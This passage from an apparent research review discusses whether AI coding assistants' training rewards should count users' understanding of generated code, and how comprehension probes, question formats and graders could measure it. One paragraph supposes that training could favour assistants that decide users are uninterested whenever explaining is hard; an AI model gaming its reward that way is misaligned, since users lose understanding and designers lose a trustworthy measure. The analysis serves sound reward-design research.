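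The available figures on how AI-written code fares over time are less encouraging. Stolze and Strässle cite a study of 302,600 AI-attributed changes in 6,299 code repositories, which found that quality problems introduced by AI persisted and accumulated. Another study, of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, found that development sped up but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from automated checks. These figures cover older tools as well as recent ones, and current agents may be better at fixing the problems they introduce. The findings are a reason for caution about relying on the agent, but they will probably go out of date.

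A more lasting reply is that an agent can only repair a fault that a person or a test has detected. When the shop's script starts choosing old addresses, it still produces a neat list, and an owner who can't tell that the addresses are wrong has nothing to report to the agent. Better agents therefore reduce users' need to maintain their artifacts, but they don't always reduce the need to verify them.

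The same reply applies to the suggestion that users can generate the program again. Ginac draws on Peter Naur, a computer scientist who argued four decades ago that the essential part of a program is a "theory" in its programmers' minds, the knowledge that lets them explain, modify and diagnose it. Naur thought that once those people had gone, it was better to discard the code and work out the solution afresh. Regenerating the code with AI takes little effort, but it produces a new program without anyone working out the solution, so Ginac considers it useless as a remedy. That is true if the aim is to restore somebody's understanding, but regenerating can still help a shop owner who only wants a working script and has a reliable way to check the new one.

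### When somebody else understands it

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review of 76 articles, most of them by practitioners, points out that a gap in one team member's knowledge need not matter if a colleague can fill it, but becomes a problem if nobody can. A reward calculated from one conversation doesn't account for what the user's colleagues know, so it could penalise an assistant for leaving a gap that the team has already covered.

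This is a good reason to let a user name somebody else who is responsible for the artifact, but having a colleague review the code may not be enough. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Each payment carries a key, and the service prevents double charging by ignoring any request whose key it has already received. Over six months, an AI reworks the retry code, and the engineer approves each change. Then customers start to see duplicate charges. The engineer goes straight to the duplicate check and finds that it works. One of the approved changes moved the step that creates the key, so every retry now arrives with a new key and is treated as a new payment.

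Ginac offers this as an illustration, not as evidence, and a more careful reviewer might have caught the change. The web-game experiment gives the general point a little support. Agent users who accepted changes file by file understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, but still fell short of the chatbot users' average. Only seven people worked this way, and they started with somewhat more knowledge of web programming.

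### Code that a stranger can maintain

Perhaps nobody has to understand the code today, as long as it is good enough for a newcomer to learn when necessary. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI help makes code harder for another developer to take over. Their preregistered experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. About half used AI assistants, mostly depending on whether they usually did. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these extended programs at random and had to add another feature without AI. They had not met the original developer. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the acceptance tests.

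| Second phase | Code written with AI help | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the 37-minute gap in the first row runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower (p = 0.56). Times varied widely between developers, and about half of all participants did not work in one sitting, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' own time estimates.

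The lack of a significant difference is only moderately reassuring. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They also ran the experiment in late 2024, before agents were common. The result is evidence against the idea that AI help makes code drastically harder for other people to change, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms, or benefits.

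Even a conclusive result would not settle whether to count the user's comprehension, because Borg and colleagues tested newcomers to the program rather than the people who had used the AI. The newcomers had to build their own understanding of the program before they could change it. One spent an hour and a half on the task and thought the edits themselves had taken less than five minutes. Some of the remaining time may have gone on setting up the software, which many participants found troublesome, but some presumably went on finding out what to edit.

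The shop's owner may be unable to fix a clean script that a competent stranger could maintain, because maintenance depends on what a person knows as well as on the code. Someone who wrote a tangled script, on the other hand, may know exactly where to look when it fails. Ginac makes a similar distinction between code and a person's understanding of it, but adds that no change to the code can reduce the gap in understanding. That goes too far, because clearer code is easier to learn. One agent user in the web-game experiment said that comments had shown where to add new features, but that the code was still much harder to understand because they hadn't fully reviewed it.

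The reward needs a different measurement for each of the two properties. A designer can score the artifact's maintainability without involving the user, for example by asking another model to extend it. That would be a better check of the artifact, but it would give the two shop owners the same score.

### Compilers, tests and proofs

Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their code into instructions for the processor, though few could explain how a compiler works. They have also long copied code and used libraries that they only partly understood. If that is acceptable, it may seem arbitrary to demand more understanding when the code comes from an AI.

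The rules of a programming language fix what a program means, so programmers can reason about their own code without reading the processor instructions the compiler produces. A request to an assistant in English leaves much more open. "Keep each customer's latest address" might mean the address on the most recent order or the one the customer edited most recently. The assistant has to pick one, and its choice may appear only in the code. If the script's owner doesn't know which one it picked, they don't fully know what the script does.

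One solution is to write the choices down. Alenezi recommends that people write and maintain a precise specification, let AI generate the code from it, and use automated checks to reject any code that breaks it. People would then rarely have to read the code, much as they rarely read a compiler's output. Alenezi cites a reported 73% reduction in security defects when the specification included fixed security rules.

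For the shop's script, a test with records out of sequence would catch the deletion of the sort, even if the owner did not know why the sort was there. A machine-checked proof would cover every possible sequence of the records, not just those in the test. Both could spare the owner much reading, but neither could establish that the owner meant the most recent order rather than the most recent edit. Somebody still has to understand what the program has been proved to do and decide whether that is what they want.

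This objection should therefore change the questions in a comprehension probe. Where strong tests or proofs exist, there is little point in asking the owner about the sort. It is more useful to ask which address the script will keep for a customer who ordered in May and edited their details in April. Users may find such questions easier, since agent users in the web-game experiment did as well as chatbot users only on questions about behaviour.

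### What projects and teams already require

Some open-source projects accept AI-written code only if the contributor understands it. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, analysed the AI policies of 209 projects. They found that 42 prohibit AI contributions and 34 allow them under substantive conditions. All 34 require contributors to understand what they submit. One policy they quote reads: "Human must fully understand and be able to explain changes."

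The sample overstates how common such rules are. Robles and German wanted a wide range of views, so they combined a survey of 1,000 popular code repositories with a list curated by volunteers, which contained many more prohibitions. Only 118 of the surveyed repositories had an AI policy.

These rules are mainly meant to protect the people who review contributions. AI has made it easy to produce a plausible change but no easier to review one, and 30 of the 34 projects mention this burden. A reviewer who asks why a change works needs an answer from someone who knows. Only 12 of the 34 projects explicitly express concern for contributors' own learning. Five projects in the wider sample exempt maintainers they already trust, which suggests that a good record can substitute for demonstrating understanding.

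These policies are a useful precedent for counting comprehension when other people will have to deal with the consequences of its absence. Contributors ask strangers to accept their code and maintain it for years, whereas the shop owner asks nothing of anyone. The policies offer little guidance on users who will deal with the consequences themselves.

The requirement is also hard to enforce, because a contributor can have an AI write the code, the description of the change and the answers to the reviewer's questions. Jellyfin, a media server project, therefore forbids AI-written text in direct communication, including comments. Robles and German conclude that disclosing AI use is not enough, and that projects may need evidence of understanding that is harder to generate.

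Some industry practitioners recommend "comprehension gates", which block a change until someone shows they understand it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describes several versions. One requires at least one person to fully understand each AI-written change before it reaches customers. Another requires the author to explain how the code normally behaves, how it can fail, and why they chose this approach. The version closest to a comprehension probe is an agent that quizzes developers about the code it has written and won't let them save the change to the project until they can explain it. These recommendations come from people worried enough about the problem to write about it, and the review does not estimate how many teams use gates or test whether they prevent later trouble.

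Other engineers think it is unrealistic to ask people to understand every line when AI produces so many. One developer told Stolze and Strässle that systems should instead have what the researchers call "operational explainability". People need not keep a complete understanding of the system in their heads, but they must be able to diagnose it and reconstruct how it works when they need to, using logs, diagrams and other tools.

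The shop's script could have this property if, for each customer, it logged the dates of the address it kept and those it discarded. After somebody deleted the sort, the log would show that the script had kept an address from March and discarded one from June. An owner who had never read the code could see what had gone wrong and describe it to a colleague or an agent.

This is an attractive compromise, and for many users a better aim than knowing the code. But it comes from a study with only five interviews, and nobody has compared it with a gate. The user also still has to know that the log exists, think to look at it, and recognise that March comes before June for a reason that matters. A designer who adopted this aim could give users a faulty result with the log and see whether they find the fault, instead of asking them about the code.

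### When the term should apply

The arguments above support a comprehension term that depends on the situation. The table gives one way to divide the cases, based on this reasoning. No experiment has tested whether assistants trained by these rules would serve people better.

| Situation | Comprehension term | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Other people will review the artifact, take it over or rely on the user's account of it | Apply | Explain, and verify if the user must vouch for it |
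| A mistake could do serious harm or be hard to undo | Apply | Verify, and explain for the riskiest parts |
| Only the user will depend on it, over a long period | Optional, offered by default | Maintain or diagnose |
| Somebody else has agreed to maintain it, and a mistake would do little harm | Optional | Verify |
| The user will soon discard it, and nothing important depends on the result | Absent | Nothing |

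Practitioners have suggested that the second row include code that handles payments, checks who a user is, deletes data, or runs database migrations, which move or restructure stored data. The architect who would accept a prototype that nobody had read also said that a database migration requires a precise understanding of every statement. Strong tests or proofs would justify asking fewer questions about the code in any row, but they would not justify skipping the question of whether the specification is right.

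When understanding is optional, the user should choose whether to learn. A shop owner may reasonably prefer to pay someone to fix the script later, and whether learning it now would save time overall depends on how often it will need attention. Users also have some idea of what they are giving up. In the web-game experiment, students who thought they understood their code better tended to score higher on questions about it. Anthropic's summary of the Trio experiment suggests that offering explanations might help users who accept them.

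Letting users decide whether they need to understand the work has two limits. First, knowing the risk does not always change what people do. The agent user, for example, rarely reviewed the code despite believing this would be "detrimental in the long run". An assistant can allow for this by offering an explanation by default and making it easy to decline. Second, users cannot waive a protection that exists for somebody else. The developer of a payment service may be happy not to understand it, but customers who are charged twice because of a bug have not agreed to that.

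The user or the nature of the task, rather than the assistant, should also determine whether comprehension counts towards the reward, and this should be settled before the conversation starts. Suppose comprehension counted only when the assistant judged that the user wanted to understand. If a poor comprehension score lowered the reward, training could favour assistants that decide users aren't interested whenever the explanation would be difficult. If a good score raised the reward, training could favour assistants that decide every user is eager to learn.

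## What a comprehension probe asks at the end of a conversation

If understanding counts towards a conversation's success, the designer needs a way to check whether the user understood the artifact. Programming teachers had this problem before AI assistants existed, because students can get a program working without understanding it, by copying it or by changing things until the tests pass. One solution is to ask students about the program they just handed in, and a comprehension probe can use the same method.

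### Questions about learners' code

Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, proposed using software to write these questions. A student submits a program and, if it passes the system's tests, gets questions about particular lines or variables in it. They called these "questions about learners' code" and preferred to ask them after the tests, partly because research suggests that people gain more from explaining their work once they know whether it is right. This timing also suits a training reward, because the artifact is final and its checks have run by then.

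Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, tried handwritten questions of this kind in a Finnish online course for working adults in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT. One exercise asked for a function that takes a musical note and a pitch and returns them together. Of the 71 students whose function passed its tests, 70 could name its two parameters. But 19 gave a wrong or irrelevant answer when asked where the parameters' values came from, and 16 did when asked how returning a value differs from printing it. Another exercise used one loop inside another to print rocket countdowns. Several students thought the inner loop printed "Lift off!", which the program prints only after that loop ends. Overall, about a third of the students struggled to explain their own code.

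*Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (2023) used the method with students starting a second programming course. According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), such students get simple questions about their own code wrong about as often as complete beginners do.

Teachers first used the questions mainly for practice. In *Integrating Questions About Learners' Code*, Caniço and Santos (2025) collected 889 answers from 13 students during a Java course. In *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners' Code* (2026), they tried the questions as an exam, giving 18 students 30 minutes to answer 15 multiple-choice questions about code the students had submitted earlier in the course. All 18 knew how many parameters one of their functions took, but 11 could not say how many times a variable was assigned a value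 when the function ran.

In these studies, students were supposed to have written the code themselves. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a course that is closer to using an assistant. Its 247 students could use AI to write their programs, but then had to answer three typed questions about them from an AI examiner. The system assesses understanding separately from authorship. One student's code showed strong signs of being machine-generated, but the student could explain it step by step and scored 92 out of 100. Another could not explain why a loop in their own script stopped, and scored 69. A comprehension probe should make the same distinction between understanding and authorship, since nobody expects users to have written the artifact.

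### From the finished artifact to a score

To probe comprehension, the designer has to choose which parts of the final artifact to ask about, produce questions with known answers, decide how much of the artifact to show the user, and score the responses numerically.

Questions about random lines of code are poor because much of any program is routine. Balepur and colleagues tied each of their reasoning questions to code that the task required, such as the part that draws the game board. Sarne and colleagues had a model propose topics for each assignment, including design choices, error handling and unusual inputs. Staff then removed about 15% of the topics, some because a student could have answered from the assignment instructions alone. Users could likewise answer some questions about a conversation with an assistant just by knowing what they asked for. The best questions are therefore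 about decisions the assistant made that the request didn't specify.

Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva suggested question templates with blanks, such as "how many iterations are performed by the loop starting on line N?" Software reads a program's text to collect facts such as variable names, and runs the program on test inputs to collect facts such as how many times a loop repeats. It uses these facts to choose templates that fit the program, fill in the blanks and work out the answers, so the answer key doesn't depend on the opinion of a person or a language model.

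Language models can write more varied questions, but can also get the answers wrong. Balepur and colleagues compromised by fixing the templates and having GPT-5.2 adapt them to each student's code. They instructed the model to make the correct option describe what the code did, even if the student had intended something else. The model also had to keep the options similar in length so that length would not give away the answer. It had to skip a question if the student had not attempted that part of the task.

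The wrong options need as much care as the right one. Caniço and Santos based theirs on common misconceptions where they could. One question asks which values a counter takes in a function that counts the divisors of 7. The answer is 1 to 8, because the counter goes up once more before the loop stops. One wrong option ends at 7 and another starts at 2, so each would attract a student who misunderstands when the counter changes.

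Whether users can see the artifact affects what the probe measures. Balepur and colleagues hid the program except for the snippet in each question. Sarne and colleagues kept the code on screen and highlighted the relevant line. Since people who maintain a program can normally open it, showing the code is the better default. Hiding it makes sense only if the designer cares about what users remember.

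Scoring is easiest when the answer is a number, a short text, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025), which applies the method to a programming language made of visual blocks, leaves only free-text answers for a person to check. Multiple-choice scores do have to allow for guessing. Caniço and Santos gave one mark for a right answer and took away a quarter of a mark for a wrong one. With four options, someone who guesses still gains a little on average:

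$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1) - \tfrac{3}{4}(0.25) = 0.0625$$

Deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer would bring the expected score from random guessing on a four-option question to zero. With only two options, the deduction would have to be a full mark.

### Six questions about one script

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) argues that the choice of task in effect defines what "comprehension" means. Researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are easy to set. Wyrich et al. (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, classified the tasks in 95 experiments. Participants answered comprehension questions in 33 of them, predicted a program's output in 26, and summarised the code in 22. They had to find a bug in only seven and extend the code in only three.

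Here is a ten-line Python version of the shop owner's script to show how the formats differ. It merges customer records from the shop and the website, with dates written year first so that they sort correctly.

```python
def latest_addresses(shop, online):
    records = shop + online
    records.sort(key=lambda r: r["date"])
    latest = {}
    for r in records:
        if r["address"] == "":
            continue
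        customer = r["email"].lower()
        latest[customer] = r["address"]
    return latest
```

Line 9 depends on line 3 in a way that is easy to miss. Line 9 replaces the customer's stored address without comparing dates, so the script keeps the newest address only because line 3 has put the records in date order.

#### Recognising the code

A recognition question might be whether the script contains `records.sort(key=lambda r: r["date"])` or `records = sorted(records, key=lambda r: r["date"])`. The script contains the first. The two lines have the same effect here, so the question mostly tests memory, like the snippet questions in the web-game experiment.

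Software can score this format instantly, but the format doesn't directly test whether the owner can explain, verify or maintain the script. It is better evidence of whether someone wrote the code or read it closely, so it is a poor choice for a reward.

#### Stating a part's purpose

Another question could be why the script sorts the records before the loop. The correct option is that sorting makes each customer's newest address the last one stored. Wrong options might be that sorting removes old customers, puts customers in alphabetical order, or groups each customer's records together.

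This question tests the ability to *explain*, although picking out a good explanation is easier than producing one. Somebody also has to check that the wrong options are really wrong. For example, "It puts the output in date order" is meant to be wrong but is partly true. Python keeps the customers in the order in which the script first stored them, so the sort does affect the order of the output. An owner who knew this could choose that option and lose a mark.

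#### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose a customer has a June record from the shop and a March record from the website. If somebody deletes line 3, which address will the script return? It will return the March address, because the website's records come second and replace the shop's.

Someone who can answer this has part of what it takes to *maintain* the script, since they can foresee what an edit will break. The answer key is also reliable, because software can delete the line and run the script. One of Balepur and colleagues' templates works similarly. It changes the loop that draws the game board so that it leaves out the last row, and asks what would happen. (The program would no longer reach the bottom row of the board.)

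If line 3 stays in place, the question is then about behaviour, and the answer is the June address. An owner who has never read the code can answer that version, so it suits people who only need to recognise a wrong result.

#### Finding a planted fault

In this format, the probe makes a copy of the script, puts a mistake in it, and asks the owner to mark the faulty line. This tests the ability to *verify*. Oertel and colleagues made their mistakes with five kinds of edit:

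- making a number too large or too small by one
- altering a condition, for example by reversing it
- altering a calculation
- swapping one named value for another, such as one type of customer for another
- altering the order of control, for example by turning an "else if" into an "if"

The researchers chose the format partly because these edits work on almost any solution and the answers are easy to grade. Every edited program still had to compile, because they wanted to test participants' understanding of the code's logic, not their knowledge of the programming language. A score should penalize wrongly marked lines as well as credit faults found, or users could do well by marking every line.

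For the shop's script, reversing the condition on line 6 would make it skip every real address and store only blank ones. That is a fair test of whether the owner reads carefully, but it has nothing to do with the sort. None of the five edits would change line 3, because it contains no number, condition or calculation. To test the rule that matters, the designer would have to add another kind of edit, such as reversing the order of a sort:

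```python
records.sort(key=lambda r: r["date"], reverse=True)
```

The answer is then line 3, because the script now keeps each customer's oldest address. A general list of edits is a useful start, but it may leave out the part of a program that its owner most needs to check.

#### Teach-back

In a teach-back, the owner explains in their own words how the script chooses between two addresses for the same customer. A good answer would be, "It goes through the records from oldest to newest, and each address replaces the one before, so the newest is left at the end." This is the most direct test of whether the owner can *explain* what the script does, because they have no options to choose from.

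Sarne and colleagues use an examiner that scores such answers from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 if it explains both what the code does and why, a 3 if it explains only what the code does, and a 1 if it fails to explain the code or contradicts it. For example, "it sorts the records and keeps one address for each customer" would get a 3. A good answer still gets at least a 4 if the user forgets a variable's name. The next question is harder after a score of 4 or more and easier after a score of 2.5 or less.

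A separate model later rescores the answers from the transcript. It has no direct access to the code, so tidy code won't make a weak explanation look better.

*Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024) proposes another way to grade explanations automatically, in which a language model turns the explanation into code that software can test. This avoids asking a model to rate the explanation, but it works badly for the shop's script. The explanation "It keeps each customer's latest address" would probably produce a correct program, even though it doesn't mention the sort. The method can therefore show that someone knows what a program does without showing that they know how it works.

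#### Extending the artifact

An extension task might ask the owner to add a third customer list, from the newsletter, without an assistant to write the code. The simplest solution is to give the function a third list and add it to the other two on line 2. If the owner adds it after the sort, the script will still run, but an old newsletter address may replace a newer one from the shop. A hidden test with one old newsletter record would catch the mistake.

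Asking the user to modify the script tests whether they can maintain it, and software can score the result by the share of hidden tests it passes. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) used a similar task, in which learners modified their own program once it was correct. Starting only from correct programs makes the scores fairer, because nobody has to fix an old mistake first.

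Balepur and colleagues let all students start from the game they had submitted, so the grading rules had to allow for faulty games. One of the 12 rules for the extended game checked only that students had kept their original ways of winning, even if those had not worked properly. But this rule and five others failed automatically if the game had no code for placing symbols or for detecting a win. Students could therefore lose marks on the extension for something missing from the original game.

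### Reports and data analyses

The same formats can be adapted to other artifacts. For a report or a data analysis, to *verify* a claim means to trace it to its source or to the figures behind it. Suppose an assistant helps a manager write that spring sales rose 12% on last year, leaving out the northern shop, which closed for refitting. Sales at the southern and western shops each rose from £50,000 to £56,000, while sales at the northern shop fell from £40,000 to £10,000. A short probe could look like this:

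| Format | Question for the manager | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a claim | Which figures give the 12%? | The southern and western shops together, which went from £100,000 to £112,000 |
| Purpose | Why does the report leave out the northern shop? | It closed for refitting, so its fall in sales says little about demand |
| Effect of a change | What would the result be with the northern shop included? | A fall of about 13%, from £140,000 to £122,000 |
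| Planted fault | Which figure in this copy of the report disagrees with the spreadsheet? | The western shop's sales, which the copy gives as £65,000 |
| Teach-back | Is the business growing? Explain to someone who has not read the report. | Sales grew at the two shops that stayed open, but total sales fell because the third one closed |
| Extension | Update the comparison for summer, when the northern shop has reopened. | The new figures, with a clear statement of which shops they include |

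The question about the effect of a change is the most revealing here, because a manager who presents the 12% without knowing that the full total fell could seriously mislead the board, even if every number in the report is correct.

Software can work out most of these answers from the spreadsheet, just as it can answer questions about a program by running it. It can't do the same for a report based on written sources. The probe could show a claim alongside two passages and ask which one supports it, or plant a fault by attaching the claim to the wrong source. But a person or a model would have to decide what each passage supports, and the answer key would be only as good as that judgement. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva noted that automatically generated questions about texts tend to be open-ended, with no definite correct answer, which makes them hard to score.

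Such probes have also been used much less. Sarne and colleagues describe a simulator by Church and colleagues that questions students about their own essays and adapts to their answers. It comes close to a teach-back for documents, but Church and colleagues have demonstrated it on only one essay, and a human examiner makes the final judgement.

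## Whether the probe measures understanding

A manager who answers all six questions about the sales report correctly may understand it well, may have guessed from the wording of the options, or may already have known the three shops so well that the conversation with the assistant added nothing. Before putting a probe score into a reward, the designer needs to know how much of the score comes from understanding. All the evidence below concerns code, so anyone probing users about reports or data analyses would have to repeat the checks.

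### Faulty questions and lucky guesses

An answer key may simply be wrong, especially if a language model wrote the questions a minute earlier. Balepur and colleagues went back over questions that students in the web-game experiment had received and checked the keys. These are the shares that passed:

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Names of functions and style rules in the program | 100% | 99% |
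| Page elements in the program (sample of 60) | 95% | 94% |
| Which of two snippets is in the program | 100% | 98% |
| Purpose of a snippet, or effect of changing it (20 per group) | 100% | 100% |

Both groups got equally sound questions, so wrong answer keys cannot explain why the agent users scored lower. Wrong keys matter more in a reward, which depends on one user's score at a time. In a 12-question probe, one wrong key lowers the score of a user who answered correctly by about eight percentage points. When software can find the answer by running the program, the designer can drop any question whose key doesn't match.

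A question with a correct answer key can also give its answer away. To test for this, Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 of the questions about a program's contents without seeing the program. They got 38% right, when guessing would give 50%. This is reassuring, but with only about 24 answers, the true figure could easily be a little above 50%.

The researchers describe this test only for the recall questions. The questions about purpose and change include a snippet, and users can answer some of them from little more than that. One asks what would happen if somebody removed the line that centres the page (the content would move to the left). A student who knew web styling could answer that without having seen the game, so the questions about changes may indeed have been too easy to separate the groups. A designer could try each question on people who have similar skills and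 know what the user asked for, but have not seen the artifact. If most of them get it right, a correct answer is weak evidence that the user learned something from the conversation.

Lehtinen and colleagues list question wording and students' experience with comprehension tasks among the factors that affect students' answers. People who answer probes regularly may therefore get better at answering them without understanding their artifacts any better.

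### Memory or comprehension

Memory may explain part of what Oertel and colleagues measured, since their participants credited it for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code and 34.3% of those in LLM-assisted code. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter:

| | Self-written | LLM-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% |
| Faults found from memory, as a share of all faults | 52% | 27% |
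| Faults left to find in some other way | 48% | 73% |
| Share of those that participants found | 76% | 72% |

Excluding the faults people remembered reduces the advantage of writing the code by hand from 8.5 points to between three and four. This calculation is approximate because it combines averages across people and relies on their own accounts. It may also understate the advantage, since the remaining faults may have been harder to find than the remembered ones. Even so, memory could account for more than half of the difference in faults found.

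Memory also affects the web-game results. The average gap between the groups was 23 points on the two types of question that asked students what was in their program, and 12 points on the two types that asked them to reason about a snippet.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the user will need. If the shop owner forgets whether the script uses `sort` or `sorted`, they can open the file and look. Remembering would save a little time, but it would be strange to reward an assistant for that. The reasons behind the code, however, may not be in the file. The script skips blank addresses, but the reason isn't written there, so an owner who has forgotten it can't recover it by reading. A probe should therefore ask about reasons and behaviour.

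However, users who can see the code can also work out answers on the spot. Oertel and colleagues' participants found 66.9% of the faults even in a program they had never seen. The programs differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that most of the 80% score on LLM-assisted code reflects general skill at reading code, and perhaps 13 points come from having worked on the program. The source of the ability matters a great deal when deciding how much credit the assistant deserves, but not when testing whether the owner can verify the script.

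### What the user already knew

Background knowledge strongly predicted comprehension in the web-game experiment. In one of Balepur and colleagues' analyses of the agent users, which controlled for how they reviewed the agent's edits, each extra ten points on the web programming quiz was associated with about five more points on the comprehension questions. A student who got four more of the 12 quiz questions right would be expected to score about 17 points higher, which is as large as the difference between the agent and the chatbot. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but even an effect half that size would matter. A reward based on raw scores would partly credit the assistant for what its user already knew.

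The operating systems course run by Sarne and colleagues raises the same difficulty. The students' scores from the AI examiner were almost uncorrelated with the quality of their code (−0.07) but moderately correlated with their grade average across the degree (0.42). The near-zero correlation is encouraging, because a probe that only graded the code again would be pointless. The correlation with grades is harder to interpret, because good students may have understood their programs better, or they may be better at answering examination questions about any program.

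One remedy is a pre-test, a short quiz on the relevant skills before the conversation starts. The designer uses past conversations to estimate what score to expect from someone with a given pre-test result, then subtracts the expected score from the actual one:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - (a + bK)$$

Here *S* is the probe score, *K* is the pre-test score, and *a* and *b* come from a regression on the past conversations. Suppose the average user scores 60% on the pre-test and 67% on the probe, and *b* is 0.51. The regression then predicts a probe score of about 57% for a novice who got 40% on the pre-test, and about 77% for an expert who got 80%. If the novice actually scores 70% and the expert 75%, their adjusted scores are +13 and −2 points, so the novice's assistant gets more credit even though the novice understands slightly less.

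This adjustment would usually be too small. A short pre-test measures knowledge imprecisely, and imprecision in *K* lowers the estimated *b*, so experts would keep some of their advantage. The pre-test also has to cover the right subject. A Python quiz would be a poor measure of how well the manager already knew the three shops.

When the aim is only to compare two assistants, random assignment largely controls for expertise, because it spreads experts evenly between them on average. Small groups can still end up uneven, and researchers seldom guard against that. Wyrich et al. found 25 comprehension experiments that gave different treatments to different people, and only six balanced the groups by experience or skill.

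### Whether a score predicts later success

We measure comprehension because users may have to do something with the artifact later. Older research does little to show whether a good score predicts that they can. Of the 95 experiments that Wyrich et al. reviewed, none examined how comprehension affects anything else. Researchers studied what makes code easier to understand and assumed that understanding is useful.

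More recent studies do find a link. In *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs*, students answered questions before a coding task, and their scores correlated at 0.467 with the number of features they then got working. The scores therefore accounted for about 22% of the variation in working features, which is useful for a short quiz. Some of the remaining variation must be due to the time limit, since nobody finished all the features.

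The relationship is steeper in the path model from the web-game experiment, where a comprehension gap of about 0.175 accounts for a loss of 0.204 on the extension task. Among students with equally good starting games, each ten points of comprehension went with roughly 12 more points on the extension. Some of that may reflect diligence, as noted earlier.

In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, 39% of the novices who had to explain the AI's code failed a later repair task, compared with 77% of those who could use the AI freely. The explanation requirement may have lowered the failure rate by teaching the novices something, and it was a weak test of understanding, because the 39% who failed the repair had already passed it.

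### Why different tests disagree

*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) also notes that each task in effect defines comprehension in its own way, and Wyrich et al. found that almost every experiment measured it differently. Even "correctness" could mean the number of questions answered, the number of identifiers recalled, or the number of failed attempts before a right answer. A person can therefore do well on one test and badly on another.

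In *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*, Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) sort the tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Analytical thinking means following what individual parts of the code do, abstract thinking means seeing how the parts achieve an overall purpose, and critical thinking means judging whether the code is correct and well written. An owner might trace the loop in the shop's script and correctly predict that it will output the June address, but never notice the general rule that the sort makes the script choose the newest address, and so would pass a prediction question but fail a teach-back.

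Bartl and colleagues wrote 12 tasks aimed at particular kinds of thinking and tried them on 34 people. Ten of the 12 needed revision. One showed a loop with uninformative variable names, which the researchers hoped participants would recognise as an overall pattern. Instead, they worked through individual details, and many confused an item's position in a list with the item itself. If the researchers had asked only for a multiple-choice answer and not also for an explanation, they would have missed this and taken the scores as a measure of abstract thinking. A second trial with eight people went clearly better, which suggests that piloting a probe this way is worthwhile.

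*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan and Chaparro, 2026) compared 14 measures of code comprehension. Five professional engineers ranked eight short Java methods by how hard they were to understand, discussing their disagreements over three rounds. Then 44 students answered questions about the same methods, with the code visible so that memory would not affect the results. The researchers ranked the methods by each measure and scored how closely each ranking matched the engineers', from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

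The best measure was the time students took to predict a method's output, at 0.86, which means agreement on about 26 of the 28 possible pairs of methods. The worst was accuracy on questions about syntax, at −0.37, so students tended to do slightly better on the methods that the engineers found harder. These results are a strong argument against filling a probe with questions about which elements a program contains, but a weaker one for timing users. Arvan and Chaparro measured how difficult pieces of code are, whereas a reward should depend on how well a particular person understands one. A user who takes a long time may be confused, careful or interrupted. The correlations were also lower and more variable for individual students than for the group average.

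Arvan and Chaparro warn against combining reliable and unreliable measures in one score. The web-game experiment's average gap of 17.5 points, for example, combines a very wide gap for recognising snippets with almost none for predicting the effect of a change. A designer who cares about maintenance should choose questions that predict success in maintaining artifacts like the user's, and report scores on any other questions separately.

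### Grading explanations with a language model

Free-form explanations avoid some of these problems, but somebody has to grade them, and human graders are an imperfect standard. Arvan and Chaparro had two researchers practise together and then grade each student's summary of a method on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

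Evidence on whether an LLM judge can match human graders is mixed, and much of it comes from related tasks. According to *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), an early grader that used only the words present in an explanation of code was about as good as typical human graders at marking it right or wrong. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people who rated feedback on such explanations agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and a language model agreed with them about 70%. The human raters had practised together, while the model had only the written criteria.

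AI graders do not always agree with human graders or with each other. Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026), in *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, found no significant correlation between AI and human grades for 79 pieces of student code. The AI's average grade was 60 and the humans' was 81. But *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites courses where structured grading criteria produced close agreement, and concludes that results depend on the criteria, the prompt and the subject. Sarne and colleagues describe an earlier AI examination in which several models graded the same students and agreed poorly. After the models consulted each other, about 60% of their ratings were within a point of one another. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models may have led each other to the same mistake.

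A judge needs to be tested on the explanations it will grade. Sankaranarayanan calibrated the grading with help from one expert in learning design, but the software recorded only the length and score of each explanation, so nobody can regrade them. Sarne and colleagues have not yet compared their examiner's grades with those of human examiners.

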